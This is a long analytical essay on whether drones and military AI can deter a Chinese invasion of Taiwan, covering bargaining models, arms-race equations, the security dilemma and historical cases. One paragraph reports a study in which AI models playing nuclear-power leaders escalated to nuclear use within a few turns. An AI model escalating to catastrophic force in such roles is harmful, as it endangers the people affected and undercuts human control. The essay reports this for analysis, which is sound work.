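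Scharre compares the US Army's purchase of 50,000 drones with Ukraine's production of four million a year, from an economy less than a hundredth the size of America's. Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and the Pentagon pays far more for American ones to avoid depending on China. Scharre also thinks that decades of buying expensive weapons in small numbers have left the United States bad at building anything cheaply or quickly. So if drones deter China at all for now, it is mostly because of what Chinese leaders expect to face in a few years.

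### Changing the expected result

In the example of the island worth 100, war is worth 40 to the challenger, so a challenger that holds only 30 attacks. Suppose the defender then acquires a drone force that cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises its losses from 10 to 15. War is now worth 25 to the challenger (0.4 × 100 − 15), less than the 30 it already holds, so it does not attack.

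To deter the challenger, the drones had to both raise its losses and worsen its odds. If they had only raised its losses, war would have been worth 35 to the challenger, and it would still have attacked. If they had only worsened its odds, war would have been worth exactly 30, and the challenger would have been indifferent between attacking and not attacking. A force that sinks many ships but lets the landing succeed may therefore not deter an attack.

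The drones deter only a challenger whose current share is worth between 25 and 40. A challenger that holds 45 would not have attacked anyway, and one that holds 20 would still attack because 25 is an improvement.

It is hard to say where China falls in this range. Heath (2025), in *China's National Security*, argues that Chinese authorities regard Taiwan as primarily a political problem, whatever Americans fear. If so, China may resemble the challenger with 45, disliking the present arrangement but preferring it to a war, with or without American drones. The drones would then be a poor investment as a deterrent, and the absence of an invasion would not show whether they had worked, because China would not have invaded anyway. But China's position could worsen. Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity* notes that some analysts think war is possible if Beijing gives up hope of a political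 deal with Taipei.

A challenger can also improve its own odds. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026), a retired submarine officer at the Center for a New American Security, argues that an invasion would not be limited to what the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can carry. He points out that China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armored vehicles directly into the water. It has also built floating bridges that let transport ships unload without a port. The ferries would allow China many more crossings than its warships alone, but they would also give the drones many more targets, most without a warship's defenses.

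An essay for the Hoover Institution puts the Chinese invasion fleet at 2,000 ships and claims that Taiwan could make two million antiship drones a year by raising defense spending from 2.5 to 6 percent of national income. Each ship would then have to survive a thousand attacks, which the essay calls impossible. The arithmetic is correct, but every drone would need to have the range to reach its ship, survive jamming and strike at a different time from the other 999. China would also have to hold off its invasion until Taiwan had finished the first year's production.

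Even a force that made a landing hopeless would leave China with other ways to attack. According to Semafor, a naval blockade or quarantine is more likely than an invasion for now. Short-range drones on the beaches would do little against ships that stopped cargo far out at sea, so the United States could deter an invasion and still face a blockade. Shugart doubts that such pressure would get Beijing what it wants politically.

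The result also depends on how well American forces use the drones. *The Pentagon's Missing China Strategy* argues that much of the American effort has gone into autonomous systems and AI without a joint plan for how the services would use them to fight China.

### Showing a rival what software can do

Suppose the defender has the drones but keeps them secret. The challenger still believes that war is worth 40, so it attacks, but the war turns out to be worth only 25 to it. The defender is also worse off, because peace was worth 70 to it and war is worth only 50, even with the drones. Revealing the drones would have prevented the war, although secrecy improved the defender's chances in it.

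A challenger that can see the drones but doubts that they work may not be deterred either. If it thinks they are as likely to fail as to work, the expected value of war is 32.5 and it attacks. It holds back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that they work as advertised.

A rival could often assess a lead in ships by looking at them, but it cannot do the same with military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that a system's level of autonomy is not directly observable. Two sea drones from the same production line may look identical in a satellite photograph, although one stops working when it loses contact with its pilot and the other goes on to find a ship by itself. A government would prove little by announcing that it had the second kind, since a bluffing government would say the same.

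A public test is more convincing, and use in war is more convincing still. The United States first used its LUCAS attack drone in combat in February 2026, against Iran, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). Chinese observers could see from this that the United States had usable numbers of the drone and commanders willing to launch it. Combat also leaves wreckage and radio signals that a rival can study. American engineers developed LUCAS itself through such study, by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed-136.

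Revealing a capability can therefore undo it. In the example, the challenger might learn how the drones recognize ships and build decoys that restore its even chance of winning. Its losses would still be 15, but war would be worth 35, so it would attack. The safest facts to reveal are those a rival cannot quickly counter, such as how many drones there are or that they are scattered across hundreds of sites. How the software picks its targets is better kept secret, although that is what a skeptical rival most needs to see.

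Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little, often after accidents, and to judge it accurately only later. He is describing the armed forces that adopt the technology, but there is no obvious reason why a rival's generals wouldn't make the same mistakes. If China is in the distrustful phase when American drones become effective, the drones could be capable of stopping an invasion and still fail to deter it. Easton's finding that Party authorities are worried about the drone plans, but probably unconvinced that they work, is at least consistent with this.

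### Would Washington send the machines?

Taiwan would use its drones if it were attacked, so the doubt is whether the United States would intervene. According to the Hoover essay, it probably would not, and Xi is likely to test American resolve, much as Hitler tested Britain's over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

Uncrewed weapons might reduce the doubt by lowering America's losses from intervening. Suppose that the United States would gain 20 by intervening, because of what it would save in Asia, but would lose 30 if it used crewed ships and aircraft. A promise to intervene would not be believable. If drones cut the loss to 10, the promise would be believable, because keeping it would be in America's interest.

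A rival could also draw the opposite conclusion. During the Cold War, American troops in West Berlin had no hope of stopping a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Losing a hundred drones would not put the same pressure on a president. A government that sends only machines may be showing that it does not care enough to send people and will stop when the machines run out.

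There is some evidence that drones strengthen deterrence and some that they weaken it. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* that drones can strengthen a threat because they let a state sustain a cheap fight for a long time, and a survey of foreign military officers partly supported this. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in *Wargame of Drones* that players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. That restraint may help keep a crisis small, but it also suggests that China could shoot down American drones without expecting much retaliation, which would make them a weaker deterrent. Neither study covered thousands of drones fighting off an invasion, where Washington's reaction to losing them would matter less than whether it had sent them at all.

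Horowitz has imagined a more drastic way to make a threat believable, which is to let the machine carry it out. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells his alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy sent the US Navy to blockade Cuba after the Soviet Union had begun placing nuclear missiles there. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to guess whether American officers would fire on a Soviet ship when that might start a nuclear war. In Horowitz's version the blockading ships are autonomous and programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line.

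If Kennedy could warn Khrushchev of this in time, responsibility for starting a war would shift to Moscow. Kennedy would have no decision left to make, so he could not lose his nerve. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same tactic in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

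Giving machines control over firing deters a rival only if the rival believes it has been done. Horowitz thinks that if Kennedy had used autonomous ships to blockade Cuba, he would have had trouble persuading the Soviets that they were truly autonomous, since Moscow could have suspected a bluff. An autonomous ship looks the same whether its automatic firing is switched on or off. The Soviets would have had the same problem if they had sent autonomous ships to Cuba and wanted Washington to stay out of their way. An autonomous ship might also fire by mistake.

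Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report an experiment on automated nuclear threats. They surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some participants read that a computer would launch the attack automatically if it detected an intervention, and others read that people would control the launch. The automated threat made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and made the members of Parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down.

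The members of Parliament did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, so believability does not easily explain why they backed down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates and may have disliked facing an opponent that nobody could reason with. Participants were also told that the automated system existed, so the experiment skipped the step that Horowitz considers hardest in the Cuban case. A real government would have to prove that its system existed, and would be very reluctant to hand over the source code.

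*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier account of the research, also reports that explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones, whether or not a machine would carry them out. Automated threats increased public support for military spending compared with vague threats, so a threat that works today may lead to a better-armed opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of automation on conventional threats to future research, but automation should add less to those threats. People have special reason to doubt that a human would order a nuclear attack, because it is so destructive and so likely to bring retaliation. They have less reason to doubt that a human would order drones to sink a landing craft.

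American leaders are unlikely to go as far as the imaginary Kennedy. Horowitz observes that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their choices about escalation. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes milder commitments, in which a law or an algorithm links a level of threat to steps that are expensive and visible but stop short of war. The American DEFCON scale, which ties the alertness of US forces to the level of danger, is an existing example. For Taiwan, such a rule might move drones out of storage whenever Chinese transport ships gathered in certain ports, while leaving the decision to fire to a person. China could watch the drones move, whereas it can't observe an autonomous ship's software.

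More believable threats do not always calm a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, sometimes against copies of themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were highly credible, meaning they tended to carry out their threats, yet their games against their own copies turned nuclear by the fourth and sixth turns. The paper concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. But the games between copies of Google's Gemini, whose threats had little credibility, turned nuclear on the first turn. With only three such pairings and many other differences between the models, the results do not show that credibility caused the escalation.

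### How fast a lead erodes

A temporary lead only postpones the attack. If the challenger in the example catches up after three years, war is again worth 40 to it, so it has the same reason to attack as before. The defender must either keep finding new advantages or use the time to reach a settlement that the challenger prefers to fighting.

Scharre writes that the United States has no discernible advantage in either drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. Cheap drones use no special technology, and Iran, which is not a leading industrial power, has sent thousands of them to Russia. Many Ukrainian drones can already steer themselves through the last few hundred meters to a target after jamming cuts the link to their pilot, and Scharre expects such features to spread widely. He estimates that Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only a few months.

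He also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years. This suggests that in most wars neither side has a large technological lead. The long American leads in stealth aircraft and precision weapons were unusual by that standard. The average does not show how quickly gaps close, however, because many of those wars were between countries that bought similar weapons from the same few suppliers.

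Parts of the American schedule look slow beside these figures. The Air Force will not have its 500 drones to fly alongside fighters until 2032, and by then China will have seen the aircraft flying for years. The drones' software can keep improving after delivery, but Chinese software can improve too. According to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026), General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, already tells American troops to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them.

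Scharre thinks the United States can at best stretch its lead in AI models from three months to perhaps 18, by restricting China's access to chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The armed forces would have to use that time to learn to fight with the technology. His cautionary example is Britain, which pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Skill in using weapons may well last longer than a lead in the weapons themselves. But skill is even harder for a rival to see than software, so it helps more in winning a war than in deterring one.

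Other sources are more hopeful about American technology. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that the US military is generally keeping its technological edge but losing the ability to field it at scale and speed. Special Competitive Studies Project's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), which proposes a new offset strategy, concedes that allied militaries are not ready for the kind of war being fought in Ukraine. Brookings' *Who holds the advantage* reports broad agreement among its contributors that the United States keeps a significant advantage in undersea warfare, although China has made large gains elsewhere. The undersea advantage is directly relevant to stopping an invasion fleet, and it has lasted far longer than any lead in AI models.

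Heath (2026) argues in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars* that outsiders seriously overstate China's ability to outfight the United States. Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, goes further and argues, according to Semafor's summary, that China cannot conquer Taiwan, that its maritime strength has only reached the level of France, Japan or Britain, and that trends in military technology now favor Taiwan and the United States.

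In his reply to Blair, Shugart counts more than twice as many naval combat vessels in China's fleet as in those of France, Japan and Britain combined. China builds more than 800 offensive missiles a year and has deployed about 600 hypersonic weapons, which are very fast and maneuverable, while the United States is only beginning to field its first. In roughly a decade, the US Air Force has built 22 hardened aircraft shelters at its bases in the region, while China has built more than 400. Shugart also notes that the roughly 200,000 drones Taiwan has proposed over five years would equal about ten days of Ukraine's planned production for 2026.

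Even so, Shugart thinks that deterrence can succeed if the United States, Taiwan and their allies invest urgently enough. His list of what to buy includes hardened bases, munitions, stockpiles and drones for Taiwan, and little of it depends on having better technology than China. Both sides of the dispute often overlook that denial only requires an attack to fail, which can happen even when the defender has no technological lead. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drone boats and antiship missiles, although Russia had the stronger navy. If cheap drones make it harder to cross a strait than to defend a beach, Taiwan could deter China with drones no better than China's own.

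Taiwan would need far more drones than it plans to buy, and it would need them before a war began, because China would try to cut off its supplies. Ukraine, by contrast, can bring in parts across its borders with friendly countries. The evidence so far supports Scharre's view that neither drones nor AI models offer a lasting lead, and Shugart's that numbers matter more. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, since Scharre's remedies include mass-producing cheap drones.

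### What the rival gets for holding back

A threat to punish a rival for an action must come with a promise not to punish the rival for holding back. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

In the example, the challenger holds 30 and war is worth 25 to it, so it should keep the peace. But suppose it suspects that the defender will later use its new strength to cut the challenger's share to 10. If the challenger puts the chance of this at one in ten, peace is worth 28 on average and it still holds back. At four in ten, peace is worth only 22 and it attacks. Deterrence fails even though the challenger knows the drones work and fully expects to face them in battle, because it no longer trusts that peace will preserve its share.

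The defender's lead makes such suspicion reasonable. Once the drones are in place, the bargaining range runs from 25 to 50, so the defender could demand part of the challenger's 30 and expect to get it. The challenger has no guarantee that the demands will end there. In Taiwan's case, China's share is mostly that Taiwan has not formally declared independence, which keeps unification possible. China's leaders could fear that a well-defended Taiwan would declare independence and end that possibility. For decades American governments offered some reassurance by saying that they did not support such a declaration.

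Kennedy faced the same difficulty in 1962. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, he knew the danger of backing Khrushchev into a corner. He chose a blockade over an immediate air strike, though any public demand to remove the missiles would still put Khrushchev's prestige at stake. The crisis ended after Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Making the blockade autonomous would have made the threat firmer, but those promises could not have come from an autonomous system.

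In Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks*, John Culver, an expert on China's military, warns that if Americans behave as though China has already decided on war over Taiwan, war becomes inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong, but the mechanism is the same as in the example. If preparations persuade Beijing that the United States has given up on peace, Beijing has less to gain from keeping it. Scobell and He, in *Half right, all wrong*, criticize Washington's debates for focusing on what China can do and neglecting what it intends, which capabilities alone do not reveal. Chinese officials face the same problem when they try to work out what American drones are for.

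American advocates of deterrence sometimes undermine it. The Hoover essay that calls for Taiwan to build two million drones a year also says there is "no middle ground" and can be no enduring accommodation between the United States and China. It expresses regret that no president has said of China what Reagan said of the Soviet Union, "we win, and they lose". A Chinese leader who took this for American policy would conclude that holding back over Taiwan would only delay China's defeat.

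Short-range drones on Taiwan's beaches could still alarm Beijing, even though they can hardly threaten the Chinese mainland. Beijing worries about losing Taiwan, and the better the drones protect the island, the less Taiwan's government would risk by declaring independence.

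## When arming for safety looks like a threat

Drones that can cross the Taiwan Strait would worry Beijing more directly than drones on the island's beaches, because an aircraft that can sink an invasion fleet in a Chinese port can also attack the port when China is not planning an invasion. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that Scharre, who rejects the term "arms race", thinks the competition in military AI looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

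*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such an option. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted them to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but British ships could still raid coasts and cut off trade.

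The dilemma can arise even when both governments only want to keep what they have. Each may arm out of fear of the other, leaving both poorer and no safer. Neither can guarantee how its successors will behave, so each must consider how a different leader might use the other's weapons.

Leaders who overlook the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty concerned only aggressors, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union would prove its guilt by objecting. An American official who assumes Beijing knows the drones around Taiwan are defensive will likewise take any Chinese response as proof that China means to invade.

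### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Whether it is a mistake to arm against a rival depends on what the rival wants. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes two opposing views that Jervis set out in a 1976 book. In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. A state makes a concession to satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival mistakes its warning for a bluff and goes too far. In the spiral model, strength provokes the rival. A state threatens its rival to make it behave, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and more willing to fight. The state then decides that its threats were too mild and makes stronger ones.

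The models imply opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can be disastrous. Many British leaders believed that a needless spiral had caused the First World War. They therefore assumed Hitler had limited grievances and made concessions to a government that wanted far more.

According to the MIT handout, threats are safest against a rival that knows its aims are larger than it admits, because such a rival will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are safer when the rival mainly wants to keep what it has. They are also safer when its demands are legitimate, or when it sincerely believes they are, because it is then less likely to conclude that threats will get it more. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, or when they would help it take more.

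These tests conflict in Taiwan's case. China's strength favors standing firm, as does the fact that the island would give its navy bases on the open Pacific. But Chinese leaders appear to believe sincerely in their claim to Taiwan, which makes standing firm riskier. The two models can also both be partly right, since American strength might prevent an invasion this year and still lead China to arm faster for the next decade.

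### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described the spiral mathematically. Let *x* be one state's military spending and *y* its rival's. Each changes over time as follows:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's spending rises or falls. On the right, *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's spending, and *a* measures how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The last term, *g*, covers everything that would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival, such as ambition or an old grievance.

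Suppose that *a* is 1 and *g* is 10 for both states. If neither reacts to the other (*k* = 0), each state's spending settles at 10. If *k* is 0.5, it settles at 20, where a reaction of 10 plus a grievance of 10 balances a burden of 20. In general, spending settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*) when *k* is less than *a*, so at *k* = 0.9 each state spends 100. That is ten times what it spends at *k* = 0, with the same grievance, because each state is more sensitive to the other. If *k* is 1, the reaction cancels the burden and spending rises forever at a steady rate. If *k* is above 1, spending rises faster and faster.

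The equations also show what happens when one state tries to get ahead. The table compares two equal states before and after one of them, the leader, becomes more ambitious and its *g* rises from 10 to 20.

| Reaction (*k*) | Each state's spending at first | Leader's new spending | Rival's new spending | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
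| 0.9 | 100 | 152.6 | 147.4 | 5.3 |

The leader spends 10 more and gains a margin of 10 if its rival does not react, but spends about 53 more and gains a margin of about 5 if its rival is very sensitive.

Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments can notice a spiral and decide not to respond to the next increase. They also run out of money. The model measures weapons only by what is spent on them, so a dollar spent on a minefield alarms the rival as much as a dollar spent on bombers, and better software that adds nothing to the budget has no effect. The model also leaves out war, so whether heavy spending makes fighting more likely has to be answered separately, from the statistical record.

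Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits Europe before 1914 well, because governments then reacted sharply to each other's defense budgets. It would be harder to apply to the United States and China. If both are copying what works in Ukraine, their budgets will rise together because *g*, the pressure to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's spending, has risen for both. This would happen even if *k*, the strength of each country's reaction to the other's spending, were zero.

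### Which weapons threaten a rival

Jervis adds two variables that Richardson's equations lack. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage: whether it is easier to destroy the enemy's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. This can be measured in money. If 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of attacking forces, each reaction can be half the size of the purchase that prompted it, and the build-up soon dies out, much as it does in Richardson's model when *k* is 0.5. If it takes more than a dollar of defense to cancel a dollar of attacking forces, each reaction is larger than the last.

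The other variable is whether rivals can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can tell them apart, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives others some warning. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: states can protect themselves only by threatening others | A milder dilemma: rivals can both be fairly safe |
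| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history, defenders have had the advantage but offensive and defensive forces have looked alike. Before 1914, Europe's generals believed they were in the most dangerous world, where attackers have the advantage and the forces still look alike. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that they had been close to the safest, but governments had already acted on the mistaken belief.

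Offensive weapons are hard to tell apart from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. Egypt needed antiaircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Jervis still thinks that some distinctions hold. A purely defensive weapon, such as a fort, can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory, so mobility and range are the best visible signs of whether a weapon is offensive.

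An uncrewed boat that carries only enough fuel to reach the middle of the Taiwan Strait nearly passes this test. Jervis found navies hard to classify, but thought vessels with a very short range could serve only for coastal defense. But range can grow quickly. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) describes how the threat from Ukraine's drone boats drove Russia's fleet out of Sevastopol. The boats then struck it at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles from Ukraine. Some now launch aerial drones at radar stations on land. China could reasonably suspect that boats built to guard the strait would later threaten its harbors.

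Long-range attack drones are more alarming from the start. Taiwan would want them to sink transport ships before the ships left port, but they would be equally useful for a surprise attack on the port itself. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses, costs under $10,000 and has a range of 150 km, roughly the width of the strait, so with a slightly longer range, a drone meant to stop landing ships could also strike the mainland. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also argues that such drones are more than cheap cruise missiles, because a pilot watching through the drone's camera can search for targets and switch between them during the flight, which makes the drone better at finding moving targets.

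AI that fuses sensor data for targeting is the hardest of the three to classify as offensive or defensive. Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video, sensor readings and weapons data into one live picture of the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Delta has helped Ukrainian commanders plan counterattacks. The same picture also helps them spot Russian assaults. Such software has no range of its own and can direct any weapons connected to it, so a state can reassure its rival more by limiting the range of its drones than by describing its software as defensive.

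Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan does fairly well by these standards, since even its outer layer of drones would begin attacking only about 80 km from the island. American drones from farther away would be harder to present as coastal defense.

### Do cheap drones favor the defender?

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war raised similar hopes. Early analyses suggested that defense had regained the advantage because $20,000 missiles could destroy half-million-dollar tanks. Jervis reports that closer study of the war left the question open.

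*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that current evidence may point to an advantage for defenders. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones make it dangerous to move within 15 to 25 km of the front. The Institute for the Study of War reported in May 2026 that neither army had been able to gather large forces near the front since late 2023. Russia gained 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025 but 2.9 a day in the first four months of 2026, not counting areas its soldiers had merely infiltrated.

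Ukraine then began using drones to support its own attacks. It retook about 200 square kilometers in five days in February 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and in March it sent armored vehicles as far as 19 km behind what had been Russian positions. These attacks might suggest that drones also favor offense.

Fearon (1997) warns against that inference in a draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. The offense-defense balance depends on how much better a state would do by attacking than by defending. A state that is stronger than its enemy does better at both. Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones by then, and Russian forces had lost access to the Starlink satellite network. Ukraine's gains may therefore show only that the side with better drones tends to win. The gains were also small, and as of late May neither side could manage a large-scale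 advance.

Drones help an attacker more when it wants to destroy things than when it wants to take ground. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (Jensen and Atalan, 2026) finds that Ukraine stops over 85 percent of Shahed-type drones, compared with about 10 percent of ballistic missiles in 2026. Even so, if Russia launches 1,000 drones, as many as 150 may get through. Drones can also force the defender to use up interceptors that cost far more than the drones themselves.

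An article in Small Wars Journal argues that China could overwhelm Taiwan's air defenses by launching thousands of drones for the price of one Patriot interceptor. It cites an estimate that Chinese factories could convert to making almost a billion armed drones a year. That is hard to believe, but even 1 percent of that number would exceed the 5 to 6 million drones Ukraine is on track to make in 2026. After destroying the air defenses, China would still have to land an army, and short-range drones would make the landing harder.

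In the Foreign Affairs article *America's Drone Delusion*, Bronk (2025) doubts that Ukraine's experience is much of a guide to a war with China. Cheap quadcopters work well in Ukraine because two worn-out armies face each other over land and neither controls the air. Bronk expects advanced aircraft, warships and missiles to decide a war in the Pacific. China has the world's largest drone industry but has prioritized crewed aircraft and ships.

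CEPA asks whether the stalemate in Ukraine reflects a general trend or an unusual war. The deadlock of the First World War lasted four years, until tanks and new infantry tactics helped break it. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda conclude that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and overcome Chinese countermeasures. They expect the balance in the Taiwan Strait to keep changing.

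The sea already helps Taiwan's defenders, and short-range drones probably add to that advantage. The case that long-range drones favor defenders is much weaker, and these are also the drones most likely to alarm a rival.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain and Germany's race to build battleships before the First World War is the classic test of these ideas. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to create a large battle fleet. Britain, an island that depended on imported food, saw this as a threat to its survival. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain. Grey thought Germany faced no such danger, because "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin".

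Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet for use against Britain, but British leaders often overlooked how easily their own navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. Each government could honestly say its own ships were for protection.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns when most battleships had four, and was faster than any of them. The ship was so superior that naval planners soon compared fleets mainly by how many dreadnoughts they had. This reduced Britain's lead, because Britain had far more of the older battleships than Germany did. Germany began building dreadnoughts in 1907 and had only a few British ones to match. By 1909 British fears of losing the race were so strong that the government ordered eight dreadnoughts instead of the four it had planned.

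Britain had some reason to go first. The United States and Japan were already designing similar ships, so the older battleships would probably have lost their value anyway. But the country with the largest lead in one kind of weapon has the most to lose when another replaces it. The United States would be in that position if cheap drones made aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft obsolete. Bronk worries instead that the United States will concentrate on drones and lose its slim remaining edge in advanced aircraft and ships.

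The spiral model explains part of the naval race. Each side's building alarmed the other, and two countries that Jervis describes as in many respects natural allies became enemies. But Germany wanted concessions from Britain as well as safety. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted it strong enough that Britain would grant them rather than risk a battle. The race also had a limit. Britain kept building more ships, and from about 1912 Germany gave priority to its army. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armor), and Germany had 17.

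British firmness won the naval race, as the deterrence model predicts, but did not keep Germany from going to war on land. Britain had also settled its disputes with France and Russia, partly out of concern about Germany, which added to German fears of encirclement.

The offense-defense balance helps explain how the First World War began. Admirals knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in harbor, so both navies prepared to defend themselves. The armies believed that attacking first would give them a large advantage, so they rushed to mobilize. But if defense had the advantage at sea, Britain and Germany should have been able to avoid a naval race. They raced partly because the same battleship could protect trade or stop it, and partly because Tirpitz wanted concessions, a motive the security dilemma does not explain.

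### Expansion, bargaining power and the record since 1648

The security dilemma applies to states that want to keep what they have. When a state wants to expand, its neighbor's defenses hold it back but don't make it less safe. China says it may take Taiwan by force. Drones that can sink an invasion fleet would make that harder, and if China builds up its forces to defeat the drones, it is not acting in self-defense. American restraint would then make an invasion easier without removing China's reason to invade.

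But China can want to expand and be insecure at the same time. American forces strong enough to defeat an invasion might also be able to cut off China's trade by sea, as the Royal Navy could cut off Germany's. China would have reason to fear this even if it gave up its claim to Taiwan. That is a reason to choose weapons that can stop a landing but do little else.

Fearon's work suggests that governments may also arm to gain bargaining power. In the example of the disputed island, a weapon that improves one side's odds shifts the bargaining range in its favor without narrowing it. Even two governments that fully trusted each other not to attack could therefore compete in weapons, each hoping to improve its terms or at least keep them from getting worse.

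Fearon also doubts that the offense-defense balance explains past wars. He infers that defense had the advantage in periods when wars were long and attritional, and that offense did when they were short and had decisive battles. By this measure, defense was stronger in Europe between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914, yet wars were more frequent in the earlier period and, on average, bloodier. Some evidence does support Jervis. Distance and nuclear weapons both favor defense. Distant states fight less often than neighbors, and the major powers have not fought one another since they acquired nuclear weapons.

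Fearon compares only two long periods, which also differed in their politics and diplomacy, and he accepts that other causes may have mattered more. The comparison is good evidence against a simple rule that offensive weapons lead to war, but it does not show that they lead to peace.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* extends a later model of Fearon's and finds that states are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off when offense has a moderate one. Wartime spending is highest when neither attacking nor defending gives an advantage, because an extra weapon then has the most effect on the result. If China developed drones and landing craft that removed much of Taiwan's natural defensive advantage, both sides could have to spend more on arms even if an invasion remained difficult.

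Fearon suggests that a strong offense can discourage war by making its results more extreme. A ruler might accept an even chance of gaining or losing a border province but refuse an even chance of conquering a rival or being overthrown. When defense is strong, rulers can fight at the edges of their territory with little fear of losing power. Drones that made a landing on Taiwan hopeless might likewise make Beijing more willing to blockade Taiwan or seize a small outlying island, since it could fail at either without endangering the Communist Party's rule.

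## When an expected lead gives a rival reason to strike first

If a Chinese government expected drones to make a landing on Taiwan hopeless within a few years, it could blockade Taiwan or seize an outlying island instead, or it could invade before the drones arrived. A force meant to deter an attack can therefore provoke one before the force is ready. Fear and misunderstanding can make this danger worse, but it exists even when both governments know exactly how strong each is and will become.

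### A promise the stronger side would break

Suppose the disputed island yields 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the rest of that time. The challenger has an even chance of winning and would lose 10 by fighting, so war this year is worth 490 to it (0.5 × 1,000 − 10).

The defender is building a drone force that will cut the challenger's chance of winning to 0.2 next year. War will then be worth only 170 to the challenger (0.2 × 900 − 10), and the defender will have no reason to offer it more than that. This year, the defender can hand over at most the whole island, which is worth 100. The challenger can therefore get at most 270 by waiting, which is less than it expects from war now, so it attacks.

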